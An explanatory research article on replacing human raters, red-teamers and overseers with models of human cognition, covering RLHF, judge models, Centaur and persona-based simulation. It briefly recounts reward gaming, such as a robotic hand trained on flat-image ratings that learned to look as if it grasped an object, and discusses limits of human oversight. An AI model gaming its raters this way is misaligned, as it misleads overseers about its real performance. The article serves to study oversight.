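# Using Learned Models of Human Cognition in Place of Human Raters and Overseers

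## What does it mean to replace a human rater with a model of one?

A human surrogate is an AI model used to produce the judgement or choice a person would have made, including any mistakes. Surrogates have become practical because large language models, which learn to predict text, can also learn to predict people. Researchers have trained some of these models on records of volunteers taking part in psychology experiments. Given the instructions and a volunteer's earlier choices, such a model predicts the next choice. AI developers pay for a great deal of human judgement, hiring people to rate the outputs of chat assistants, take part in safety tests and check the work of AI systems. A model that predicts people well looks like a cheaper way to get the same judgements.

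### The human jobs in question

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find that AI development relies on human judgement at every stage, from choosing training data to overseeing finished systems. Surrogates could plausibly take over three of these jobs.

A rater compares or scores outputs, most often two answers to the same request, and developers use the results as training data. Red-teaming means deliberately testing a system for harmful behaviour before or during its use. In these tests, people may play an ordinary user, such as someone asking for medical advice, or a target, such as someone the system might talk into a bad investment. An overseer reviews what an AI system has done or is about to do, and approves it or stops it.

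Overseeing is probably the hardest of these to do well. UK AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, expects automated filters to do the early screening and people to confirm any consequential action that follows. Nearly everything these people review is fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare failure, and they often have to review unfamiliar code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that overseers must play several roles at once and face a massive amount of relevant content, and that governance frameworks barely address whether anyone can realistically keep up.

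### How ratings become training

Rating has the most developed mathematics, and it already involves a model of the rater. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, places it within post-training, the later training that turns a base model (one trained only to predict text) into an assistant. Starting from a model that can follow instructions, developers proceed as follows:

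1. They sample pairs of answers from the model and ask people which answer in each pair is better.
2. They fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. It takes in an answer and gives out a single number.
3. They adjust the first model by trial and error so that its answers earn high numbers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The second step needs a rule that links numbers to choices. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The usual rule, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, is

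P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored answer's probability to 0.73, and a two-point lead raises it to 0.88, so the rule allows for raters who sometimes pick the lower-scored answer. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make people's choices as probable as possible.

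That formula has no term for quality. If raters favour long answers, r rises with length. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the reward model as one that "imitates" human evaluations. It recounts how developers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object in a three-dimensional scene, using ratings from people who saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping the object. A reward model could predict those raters' judgements perfectly and still be useless for teaching a hand to grasp. Training hard against such a model's score can raise the score while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

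So every reward model is already a learned model of its raters. It is narrow because it covers only one kind of judgement. Its formula has no term for who is rating, so it blends all the raters into one.

### A good judge makes a poor surrogate

Many developers now ask a language model, instead of a person, which answer is better. A model asked for its own verdict, regardless of what a person would have said, is called a judge model. A small calculation shows why judge models and human surrogates can't be the same thing, although people often treat them as if they were.

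Suppose that in each of 100 pairs of answers, one answer is better. A human picks the better one 70 times and a judge model picks it 90 times. Each pair has only two answers, so when both are wrong, they agree. If both are wrong on w pairs, both are right on 60 + w, and they agree on 60 + 2w. The judge model makes only 10 errors, so w is between 0 and 10, and they agree on between 60 and 80 pairs.

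Even in the best case, where the human shares all of the judge model's errors, the two disagree on 20 pairs, all of which the judge model gets right. The judge model is therefore too accurate to be a copy of the human. A perfect surrogate would match the human on all 100 pairs and would be right on only 70 of them.

The limits on w are an instance of the Fréchet bounds, a classical result on how often two events can occur together, given how often each occurs. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies them to a related problem, in which one model checks another and agreement may hide a mistake that both have made.

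Where agreement falls inside the range also matters. If the human and the judge model erred independently of each other, they would still agree on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of pairs. A developer who reports that a model "agrees with humans 66% of the time" may have found no resemblance at all. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency:

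κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Here agreement means being right or wrong on the same items. The judge model in the example can score at most (0.80 − 0.66) / 0.34, or about 0.41, while a perfect copy scores 1. Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to image recognition and found that people agreed with each other well beyond chance on which pictures were hard. The consistency between people and sixteen standard image-recognition networks was close to zero in two of the experiments, one on line drawings and one on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

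Language models and human raters resemble each other more than that, though still not closely. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave people and AI models 3,957 questions from safety-relevant tasks, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of them and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%, but they were often right on different questions. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions and only the model on 15.5%, so their answers differed on at least 28.2%. Shi and colleagues treat these differences as an opportunity, because a perfect method of choosing between the two sources would be right 78.0% of the time, but they count as errors when the model is meant to replace the people.

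### Which job needs which model

For rating, the choice depends on what the ratings are for. If the answers are true or false, a developer wants accuracy, so the judge model that gets 90 right is better than a faithful copy of a person who gets 70 right. If the question is which of two poems readers will enjoy, the answer depends only on what readers prefer, so the model's task is to predict their preferences. Most real rating involves both kinds of question. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that human approval does not indicate correctness on research tasks that are hard to supervise. A faithful surrogate would carry that fault into training faster than human raters would.

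Red-teaming with simulated users or targets much more clearly requires a surrogate. Suppose people would fall for 30 of 100 misleading sales pitches, but a stand-in with better judgement falls for only 10. The test then understates the danger to real people by a factor of three. The stand-in also needs to fall for the same pitches as people do, because if it fell for a different 30, developers would fix the wrong ones.

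Whether a model of a human overseer should reproduce human lapses depends on its use. There is no reason to want them in a second check on a working AI agent, where the aim is to catch errors. But someone designing a procedure for human overseers needs to know whether it works despite their lapses, and a model less prone to lapses than they are is of no use for testing that. This applies to debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a person who decides, and to other methods of scalable oversight, which help people supervise AI work they could not judge well unaided. *Confirmation bias* (2025) identifies human cognitive biases as an important source of uncertainty about whether such methods will succeed in practice.

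### Three ways to build one

The simplest surrogate is an ordinary chat model prompted to answer as a person would, perhaps a person of a stated age or background. It needs no new training. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) tested off-the-shelf models in place of the participants in an experiment on how accurate people think political headlines are. Some models reproduced the direction of the human effects, while others exaggerated or distorted their size.

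A model trained on ratings, such as a reward model, learns from real raters' judgements, but usually only within one kind of task. User simulators, which are closely related, learn to continue a conversation as its human user would. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) provides some evidence that training adds something prompting does not. On 909 conversations in which real users had rated an assistant's help with maths or with writing documents, ratings from specially trained simulators tracked the users' own ratings better than those from prompted models did.

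The third way is behavioural fine-tuning, which means training a language model further on records of people's choices in experiments. The best-known result is Centaur, which *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) credits with establishing the approach. This approach is the most ambitious, because its developers want one model that predicts people's behaviour across many tasks. It is also the least tried in the jobs described above, so much of the evidence about how these models would perform there comes from prompted chat models and reward models.

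Machine-learning papers often use "surrogate" for any substitute that is easier to obtain than the measurement one wants. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts judge models as surrogates in that sense. "Human surrogate" is a narrower term for a model that is meant to reproduce what the person would have said.

### Why anyone wants one

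The obvious reason to replace human raters with a model is money. Lambert estimates that a single preference costs between one dollar and more than ten from a human, and less than one cent from an AI model. Experts cost far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised that rate for civil rights attorneys. People also take time to recruit, and they get tired.

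None of this is a reason to prefer a surrogate to a judge model, which is just as cheap. A surrogate also wouldn't solve most of the problems with human supervision. Voudouris and colleagues list five bottlenecks: people's judgements are biased and shift with context, their values differ and conflict, they can get through only so much material, they have trouble working out what would have happened otherwise, and they can't verify work beyond their expertise. A faithful copy of a person could get through more material, but by design it would reproduce the other four problems.

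The better argument for surrogates is that they reproduce the systematic errors that human raters share. Such errors in the judgements used for training are the first problem on UK AISI's cognitive science agenda. Random slips tend to cancel out when enough people rate the same item, but shared errors do not, and training can build them into the model. AISI considers an AI model that knows more about its task than its raters, who can't immediately see how good its outputs really are, and asks how developers can use those raters' judgements and still get good outputs. It suggests many methods to try, including giving more weight to confident raters, pooling raters' answers, letting raters talk before they decide, allowing them more time, and giving them weaker AI assistants.

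Each suggestion comes in many versions, and AISI wants researchers to test them on people. With a surrogate that made the same mistakes as people, a team could try hundreds of versions cheaply and test only the promising ones on human participants. It could also study manipulation without exposing anyone to it. Researchers have duties to human participants that they don't always meet. For example, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no explicit consent procedure and no content warnings, though its tasks included material on deception and potentially harmful actions.

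Psychology is a natural place to look for the mistakes that a model of a human rater should reproduce. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point to decades of experiments on how people misjudge options. Adding an irrelevant third option shifts people's preference between the first two, seeing an arbitrary number skews their estimates, and they stop searching once something seems good enough. Researchers have rarely applied this work to rating open-ended text. A model trained on such experiments might learn these distortions, but researchers would need to test whether they also appear when it rates a chatbot's answers.

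### Scoring a prediction of a person

The usual measure of how well a surrogate predicts people's choices is negative log-likelihood (NLL). *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), for example, uses it to assess Centaur. Before each choice, the model assigns a probability to every option. If it gave probability p to the option the person then took, it scores −ln p for that choice, and its NLL is the average over many choices. Lower is better. A model that gave the person's choice a probability of 0.9 scores 0.105, and one that gave it 0.1 scores 2.303. Guessing between two options gives each a probability of 0.5 and scores ln 2 = 0.693, so a model must score below 0.693 on two-option tasks to show that it has learned anything about the people.

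The score penalises false confidence, which a count of correct guesses would miss. Suppose people in some situation choose A 70% of the time, and the model has no information that distinguishes one occasion from another. The best possible forecast gives A a probability of 0.7 and scores 0.611 on average. The remaining error comes from variation in the people themselves. A model that gives A a probability of 0.99 predicts the more common choice just as often, but it scores about 1.39, twice as bad as a 50/50 guess. Developers use the same measure when they fit a reward model r to raters' choices, because they minimise the average of −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is the NLL of those choices.

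## How are language models trained to predict human behaviour?

Behavioural fine-tuning also minimises the NLL of people's choices, but the choices come from psychology experiments instead of ratings of chatbot answers. The best-documented example is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that Meta had trained on ordinary text.

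### Turning experiments into text

A language model reads text, so the experiments had to become text first. Binz and colleagues looked for studies with public records of every individual choice, kept those that would lose little when put into words, and transcribed them by hand. Each transcript covers one volunteer's whole session: the instructions, what the volunteer saw, each choice and any feedback. Double angle brackets mark the choices. Here is an invented example, much shorter than a real one:

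```
You will choose repeatedly between two slot machines, J and F.
Your goal is to win as many points as possible.

You press <<J>> and get 40 points.
You press <<F>> and get 65 points.
You press <<F>> and get 30 points.
You press <<J>> and get 55 points.
```

The finished collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments, or about 178 choices per person. Its text is roughly 254 million tokens long, or about 24 tokens per choice. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

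Transcribing experiments into text lost some details. In one sample transcript in the supplement to *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, a task about reacting to colours has become a task about the words "colour1" and "colour2".

### Training on the choices alone

As the model works through a transcript, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Ordinary training penalises it for every token it predicts badly. Binz and colleagues counted this penalty, or loss, only on the marked choices. The model still receives the rest of the transcript as context, but it isn't trained to predict it. Otherwise most of the training would go into predicting instructions and payouts, and payouts depend on the slot machines, so learning to predict them would teach the model little about the person.

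Suppose that a model reads the invented transcript and assigns these probabilities to what the volunteer actually did:

| Choice | What the model has read by then | Probability it gave the choice | Loss (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | The instructions | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| F | J paid 40 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| F | J paid 40, F paid 65 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| J | As above, then F paid 30 | 0.40 | 0.916 |

The losses add up to 2.526, so the average over four choices is 0.631. Training adjusts the parameters slightly to make those four probabilities higher, then moves on to more transcripts. The model is always given the volunteer's real earlier choices, even where it predicted something else. This makes the exercise a predictive test, in which a model forecasts a person's next choice from the earlier ones.

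Binz and colleagues left Llama's own parameters alone and trained a small add-on, using a technique called low-rank adaptation. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers X by a large grid of parameters W. The technique freezes W and adds a correction:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ is tall and thin, L₂ is short and wide, and α scales the correction. Only L₁ and L₂ change during training. For a W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers, Centaur's L₁ has 8 columns and its L₂ has 8 rows, so together they contain 131,072 numbers. Across the whole model, these added matrices, called adapters, have roughly 100 million parameters, or 0.15% of Llama's size.

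Training Centaur took about five days on a single data-centre processor. It used only one pass through the data because longer training led to overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Centaur is therefore a fairly light adjustment of Llama, and nearly everything it has learned about language and the world comes from Meta's original training. An AI company with records of its own raters' decisions could repeat this process without a large budget.

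### How well Centaur predicted people

NLL is easier to interpret when converted into a probability. If a model's NLL per choice is x nats (the unit for natural logarithms), then e^(−x) is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the choices people made. For example, an NLL of 0.52 converts to about 0.59, the same score the model would get by giving a probability of 0.59 to the option the person chose every time. This does not mean that the model guessed correctly 59% of the time.

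In the main test, Binz and colleagues trained the model on data from 90% of the participants in each Psych-101 experiment and tested it on the rest. They then tested it on three experiments from outside Psych-101, each less like the training data than the last. The table gives NLLs, with the typical probability per choice in brackets.

| Test | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialised cognitive model |
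|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 (0.64) | 0.58 (0.56) | 0.56 (0.57) |
| New cover story | 0.51 (0.60) | 0.63 (0.53) | 0.61 (0.54) |
| New task structure | 0.42 (0.66) | 0.62 (0.54) | 0.98 (0.38) |
| New domain: logical reasoning | 1.65 (0.19) | 1.92 (0.15) | None |

Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the tasks differ in how many answers are possible and how predictable people are.

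Fine-tuning improved predictions for new people in every experiment, and Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one. The average gains were modest. Cohen's d, which is the gain divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.20 over Llama and 0.18 over the specialised models. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The results look overwhelmingly significant mainly because the tests treat nearly a million responses as separate observations.

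#### The rival models

The rivals were 14 cognitive and statistical models, each written for particular kinds of task. For several slot-machine tasks the rival was a version of the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of how people learn from rewards. It keeps a value V for each machine, and after each payout it moves that value part of the way towards what the machine paid:

new V = old V + learning rate × (payout − old V)

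If J and F in the invented transcript both start with a value of 50 and the learning rate is 0.3, J's value drops to 47 after it pays 40, and F's value rises to 54.5 after it pays 65. The probability of choosing F next is sigmoid(a × (54.5 − 47)), where a measures how sharply people respond to differences in value. With a = 0.1, the probability is 0.68. The version that Binz and colleagues used also accounts for which machine the person chose last and how often they have chosen each one.

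That is a real theory of learning, but some of the other rivals were not. For six kinds of task, including the memory tests, the rival was just a table of how likely people are to give each response when a given response is correct, so beating it doesn't mean much. Each rival also used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could adjust to a particular volunteer based on what they had done so far.

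Centaur predicts a person's answers much better when it is given their earlier ones. Binz and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling (the best prediction possible given that people's answers vary unpredictably) for two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and money later. Centaur exceeded the estimate in both, which is possible because the estimate doesn't account for patterns across one person's answers. When it had to predict each answer without the others, it only matched the specialised models, at roughly half of the ceiling. If the same holds for rating, a surrogate for a human rater will need many of that rater's earlier ratings.

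#### Unfamiliar experiments

To test Centaur on a new cover story, Binz and colleagues used the two-step task, in which a person's first choice affects which options come next. The versions in Psych-101 are about spaceships that visit planets in search of treasure. The test version was about magic carpets, and Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the models it was compared with.

The new structure was Maggie's farm, a three-option game that extends a two-option game in Psych-101. The specialised model scored 0.98, barely better than the 1.10 (ln 3) expected from pure guessing among three options. Its parameters came from the two-option game and evidently didn't carry over, so the size of Centaur's lead over it reflects the specialised model's weakness as much as Centaur's strength. The gap of 0.20 nats between Centaur and Llama is a better guide to Centaur's strength.

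The logical reasoning test used questions modelled on the US law school admission test. Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of Psych-101, although it does include problems about probability and causes. Fine-tuning helped here too, with a Cohen's d of 0.23. They had no specialised model to compare with, because nothing in the training data was close enough to fit one.

Six further tests covered moral dilemmas, economic games, two kinds of learning from natural images, everyday behaviour and a long sequential decision task. Centaur had a lower NLL than Llama on all six, though the difference on the sequential task was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). A smaller version based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama predicted behaviour well on tasks similar to its training data but less reliably on tasks that differed more.

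#### Letting the model make the choices

All of those results come from predictive tests. Binz and colleagues also ran generative tests, in which the model makes the whole sequence of choices itself and the researchers compare the result with human behaviour. These tests are harder because the model has to build on its own earlier choices instead of a real person's record.

In a two-machine game that measures how people explore, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and they explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In the two-step task, some people plan ahead, others repeat choices that were rewarded, and many mix the two. Centaur's simulated runs covered the same range, whereas a model of the average person would have produced only the middle of it.

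A third test used a game in which the player guesses what someone else will do. Like the original volunteers, Centaur predicted humans much better (64% correct) than artificial agents with matched statistics (35%). A model that stands in for people should share this weakness. However, three tasks are limited evidence, and critics have since disputed how humanlike Centaur's behaviour is.

### More people, and the same people twice

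Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced Psych-201, the successor to Psych-101, in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. The dataset contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants, about three and a half times as many participants as Psych-101. The team put out a public call on social media, and researchers sent in transcripts of their own experiments, which were lightly checked for formatting errors and bugs. Psych-201 also records participants' details, such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers, and includes more studies of children and of people in different countries.

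Researchers have so far used Psych-201 mainly to test existing models, including post-trained chat models. One of the models tested, Centaur, predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did on Psych-201 tasks it had never trained on, with an average Cohen's d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). The effect is fairly small, but it is some of the best evidence that behavioural fine-tuning teaches a model something general about people.

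Neither collection was designed to follow one person from task to task, which limits what a model can learn about individuals. A model can learn from Psych-101 that some people gamble more than others within a card game, but not whether those people are also more generous or impatient. This matters if a developer wants to predict how a particular rater would judge something new.

Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, collected the missing kind of data in a public dataset, Cross-Psych-101, which has 261,551 decisions by 591 people across 12 tasks. The tasks fall into four groups: learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, working out categories and quantities, and sharing money with others. Each person was assigned the six tasks in two of these groups. They then trained a model, also called Cross-Centaur, to predict a person's choices in one task from a description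 of that task and a transcript of the same person doing another.

Asano and colleagues compared Cross-Centaur with a model that they also call Centaur, though it is much smaller than the original. It is Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, fine-tuned on Psych-101. Cross-Centaur is the same model after further training on the new data. For people who were not in the training data, Cross-Centaur's NLL across different tasks was 0.04 to 0.08 nats lower. At the top of that range, the typical probability per choice rises from 0.45 to 0.49, and at the bottom it rises from 0.44 to 0.46. These gains are well below the 0.14 nats that separated the original Centaur from Llama.

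Part of the gain also only offsets a loss from fine-tuning, since the small Centaur predicted people worse than the untuned Qwen3-8B in five of the eight cross-task comparisons. Compared with the untuned Qwen3-8B, Cross-Centaur gained between 0.025 and 0.103 nats, with the largest gains on the reward-learning tasks.

To find out how much of this came from knowing the individual, Asano and colleagues replaced each person's transcript with a stranger's. Predictions got worse by 0.068 nats for risks and delays and 0.054 for sharing money, but only 0.006 for categories and quantities. So people's behaviour in one task helps predict their behaviour in another, at least for matters of taste such as risk and fairness.

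The benefit almost disappeared on new tasks. When Asano and colleagues left a task out of the extra training altogether, Cross-Centaur beat the small Centaur on nine of the twelve tasks and lost on three. The average gain was 0.006 nats, which would raise a typical probability of 0.45 to about 0.453. So to predict how a particular person will rate something, a developer would probably need records of other people doing the same kind of rating.

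Xie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Be.FM*, instead aimed mostly to predict the behaviour of populations. They fine-tuned 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on economic games played by 68,780 people on MobLab, a teaching and research platform. They also trained on personality questionnaires from 17,667 people and summaries of 2,703 economics papers. For each game, they drew 1,000 answers from the model and compared their distribution with the human one using the Wasserstein distance, which is lower when two distributions are closer.

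In a game about contributing to a shared fund, the larger Be.FM matched people more closely than the other models, scoring 3.4 against 11.3 for the Llama model it came from and 21.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But the original Llama model was closer to people on which offers they would accept in a bargaining game. Xie and colleagues had less success predicting individuals. When the larger Be.FM predicted personality scores from age, race and gender, the correlation with the real scores was only 0.13. Be.FM's approach might help someone simulating a crowd of users, but it offers little to someone who needs to predict how a particular rater would judge a particular answer.

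### What the training data contain

The supplement to the Centaur paper sorts the 160 experiments under 46 headings. A large share are bandit tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payouts, as in the slot-machine example. Others involve gambles, lists of words or digits to remember, and objects to sort into categories. In one game, people pump up a balloon for points and lose them if it bursts. This game supplies 1,496,974 choices, or 14% of the total, and nearly all the choices in its sample transcript are to pump again.

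None of the 46 headings covers people rating AI answers, computer code or arguments. The closest is probably an experiment in which people choose between two products after seeing four experts' verdicts on each. As in a preference rating, people pick one of two options, but each option is a row of four ones and zeros. Binz and colleagues found that people combined two shortcuts, counting the positive verdicts and giving extra weight to the most reliable expert. Raters may well use similar shortcuts on long answers, but Psych-101 contains no examples of this.

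Psych-201 comes somewhat closer to the work of raters and overseers. Its list of added studies includes experiments on spotting phishing emails, understanding short texts and judging whether sentences are grammatical. Another study is about how people's politics affect which historical research they would like to see published, which is at least a judgement about scholarly work. The entry labelled "inductive argument evaluation" cites a paper on a different subject, how people respond to deceptive signals in cybersecurity. The list has no study of people comparing chatbot answers or reviewing code, and neither activity is among the 12 tasks in Cross-Psych-101 or the games and questionnaires behind Be.FM.

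The participants may also differ from the people whose judgement AI developers need. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 leans heavily towards Western, educated and wealthy populations, and that it leaves out individual characteristics such as age and personality. Most of its tasks require no expertise, so they offer little evidence of the mistakes lawyers or programmers make when checking work in their own field.

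The material most relevant to oversight is on attention. Psych-101 includes a go/no-go task in which 463 people had to press a key when they saw one colour and hold back when they saw another, over hundreds of trials. Pressing at the wrong moment is roughly the kind of lapse that worries designers of human oversight. But in the sample transcript, the double angle brackets mark only the key presses, not the phrase "press nothing". Since there is only one key, the marked text is the same every time. If training followed those marks, the model was never scored on whether a person would press or hold back, which is where the lapses occur.

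## Can an ordinary chat model play the human instead?

Most surrogates in use are ordinary chat models without behavioural fine-tuning. Post-training rewards these models for helpful and correct answers, but people's choices are often neither. Chat models can be good at estimating a group's average answer, but the people they simulate tend to be too rational and too similar to one another.

### Base models predict people slightly better

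The broadest comparison is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, in which Binz and colleagues tested models on Psych-201. They used Qwen, Llama and Olmo, three families whose developers publish both base and post-trained versions. For each experiment, they expressed the difference in NLL between a base model and its post-trained version as Cohen's d, then averaged over experiments.

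Post-training made the predictions worse. The average d was 0.11 for instruction-tuning (training to follow users' requests), 0.14 for training in step-by-step reasoning and 0.07 for training to handle images. The base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison. The chat models' predictions were even worse in the standard chat format, so these figures reflect their better results.

The gap has grown with each generation of instruction-tuned Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, which suggests that changes in post-training widened the gap.

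Post-training reduced the models' match to human behavior most in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, which includes tasks like deciding whether a string of letters is a word. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up the shortcuts people use when they reason, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This is a problem for simulating an overseer, since much of an overseer's work is following arguments, and an accurate simulation has to miss some of the flaws a human would miss.

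Overconfidence may partly explain why post-trained models have worse NLL than base models, since NLL penalises it even when a model correctly identifies people's most likely choice. But it can't be the only cause, because post-trained models also identify that choice less often than base models do, and overconfidence alone wouldn't lower their accuracy.

With a d of 0.11 or 0.16, the choice of model hardly matters for a single prediction. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the post-trained model would be worse than one from the other model about 53% of the time at 0.11, and between 54% and 55% of the time at 0.16. But when a developer simulates ten thousand people, errors that lean the same way don't cancel out. The test was also easier than acting as a person from scratch, because the models were given each volunteer's real earlier choices.

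### Haggling, bluffing and lotteries

In some settings the gap is much larger, and in others it reverses. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. People split a sum of money, haggled over a price, decided whether to believe a seller, or played two classic games of cooperation and coordination. Their opponents were language models or strategies taken from one. For each pair, it tested which model's probabilities correlated better with people's decisions.

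The base model won 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In the bargaining game, among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base version's correlation was typically 0.36 higher. Base models also won 32 to 4 in the seller game, which is the closest to a safety test for manipulation because the seller profits from every sale, whether or not the product is good.

Changing the instructions didn't close the gap. Shapira and colleagues asked the models to predict what a human would do and tried describing the player as naive, emotional or selfish. Across ten such wordings in two of the games, base models did better in 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

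Post-trained models did better when there was no history to react to. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on one-shot games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries, and they also did better in the opening round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training pushes a model towards what people ought to do. People come fairly close to that in a simple, isolated decision, but after a few rounds they start to bluff, hold grudges and return favours.

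This qualifies the Psych-201 finding that post-training hurt in every domain. The two studies' results may differ partly because the Psych-201 transcripts contain each person's earlier choices, and partly because NLL penalizes overconfidence, which has little effect on correlation.

Shapira and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the mathematics of RLHF. When training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal end result is

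π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β),

where π₀(x) is the starting model's probability of response x, r(x) is its reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that people reject a mean offer 60% of the time and accept it 40% of the time, and that the base model has this right. If accepting earns one more point of reward than rejecting and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of accepting by e², or about 7.4. The model now accepts 83% of the time. It has become more confident and has also changed its favourite, which would explain why accuracy falls while NLL rises. The weak point in this account is that raters score answers to users, not moves in a bargaining game, so it has to assume that the preference for agreeable answers spreads.

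### Telling the model whom to play

Many researchers add a persona, a description of the person the model should act as. Binz and colleagues began each transcript with an interview in which the volunteer gave their age, gender, nationality, education, any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results, where these were on record. The effect ranged from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02, which is practically zero. The benefit was no larger in studies of how behaviour changes with age, where knowing the volunteer's age should have helped.

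Much longer personas do little better. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions to create a "digital twin" of that person. They then asked both the people and their twins new questions, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, with the gap measured as a fraction of the answer scale's range.

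| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The long record made the twins somewhat better at ranking people by score, but it barely brought their predictions closer to each person's actual answers. Peng and colleagues also got modest results at best with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, a 2026 evaluation using personality questionnaires, similarly found that a model can have a low average error while its predictions stay close to the population average.

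A chat model predicts a person's answer better when given that person's answers to closely related questions. On *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a set of 12 behavioural science tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted a person's answer to a personality question 30.7% of the time from demographics alone, and 49.0% of the time when given the person's other answers to the same questionnaire. Asano and colleagues found much the same with Cross-Centaur, which gained little from information about a person on new kinds of task.

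Personas can still help predict the preferences of a population. Suppose that 60% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer a chatty answer, and that the two groups are equally large. Without knowing someone's age, the best forecast is 50%, with an NLL of 0.693. Knowing their age lowers the NLL only to 0.673, so it barely helps predict one person's preference. But simulating a thousand people from each group would reveal the 20-point difference. A developer could also reweight the groups to estimate that a user base that is 80% young would prefer the chatty answer 56% of the time.

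This only works if the model has the group differences right, and it often doesn't. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) scored models on how well they predicted the way a group's answers divide, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving every answer the same probability. Five leading models each scored 1 to 5 points lower when predicting one demographic group instead of the general population. The average loss was largest, at 10 points, for groups defined by how religious they were. Groups differ a lot on the questions used, so these losses are probably close to the worst case. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) adds that richer personas improved comparisons between groups for some models and made them worse for others.

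### Forecasts that treat people as rational

Chat models also consistently overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict choices between gambles, using 9,831 problems that real people had answered. Their benchmark for rational choice was to take the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A 50% chance of $100 has an expected value of $50, so it is the rational choice over a certain $40, but plenty of people would take the $40.

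People's choices correlated with the rule at 0.48. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its forecasts correlated at 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with people's choices. Without step-by-step reasoning, its forecasts were noisy and matched neither very well (0.28 with the rule and 0.48 with people). Giving the imaginary gambler a demographic profile made no real difference. GPT-4o's forecasts came closer to human choices when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

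People also overestimate how rational others are. In a second task, participants saw what somebody had chosen and inferred what that person liked, and they generally reasoned as if the choice had been rational. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.97. A developer who reads a few simulated users to see whether they seem human could therefore easily approve ones that are far too rational.

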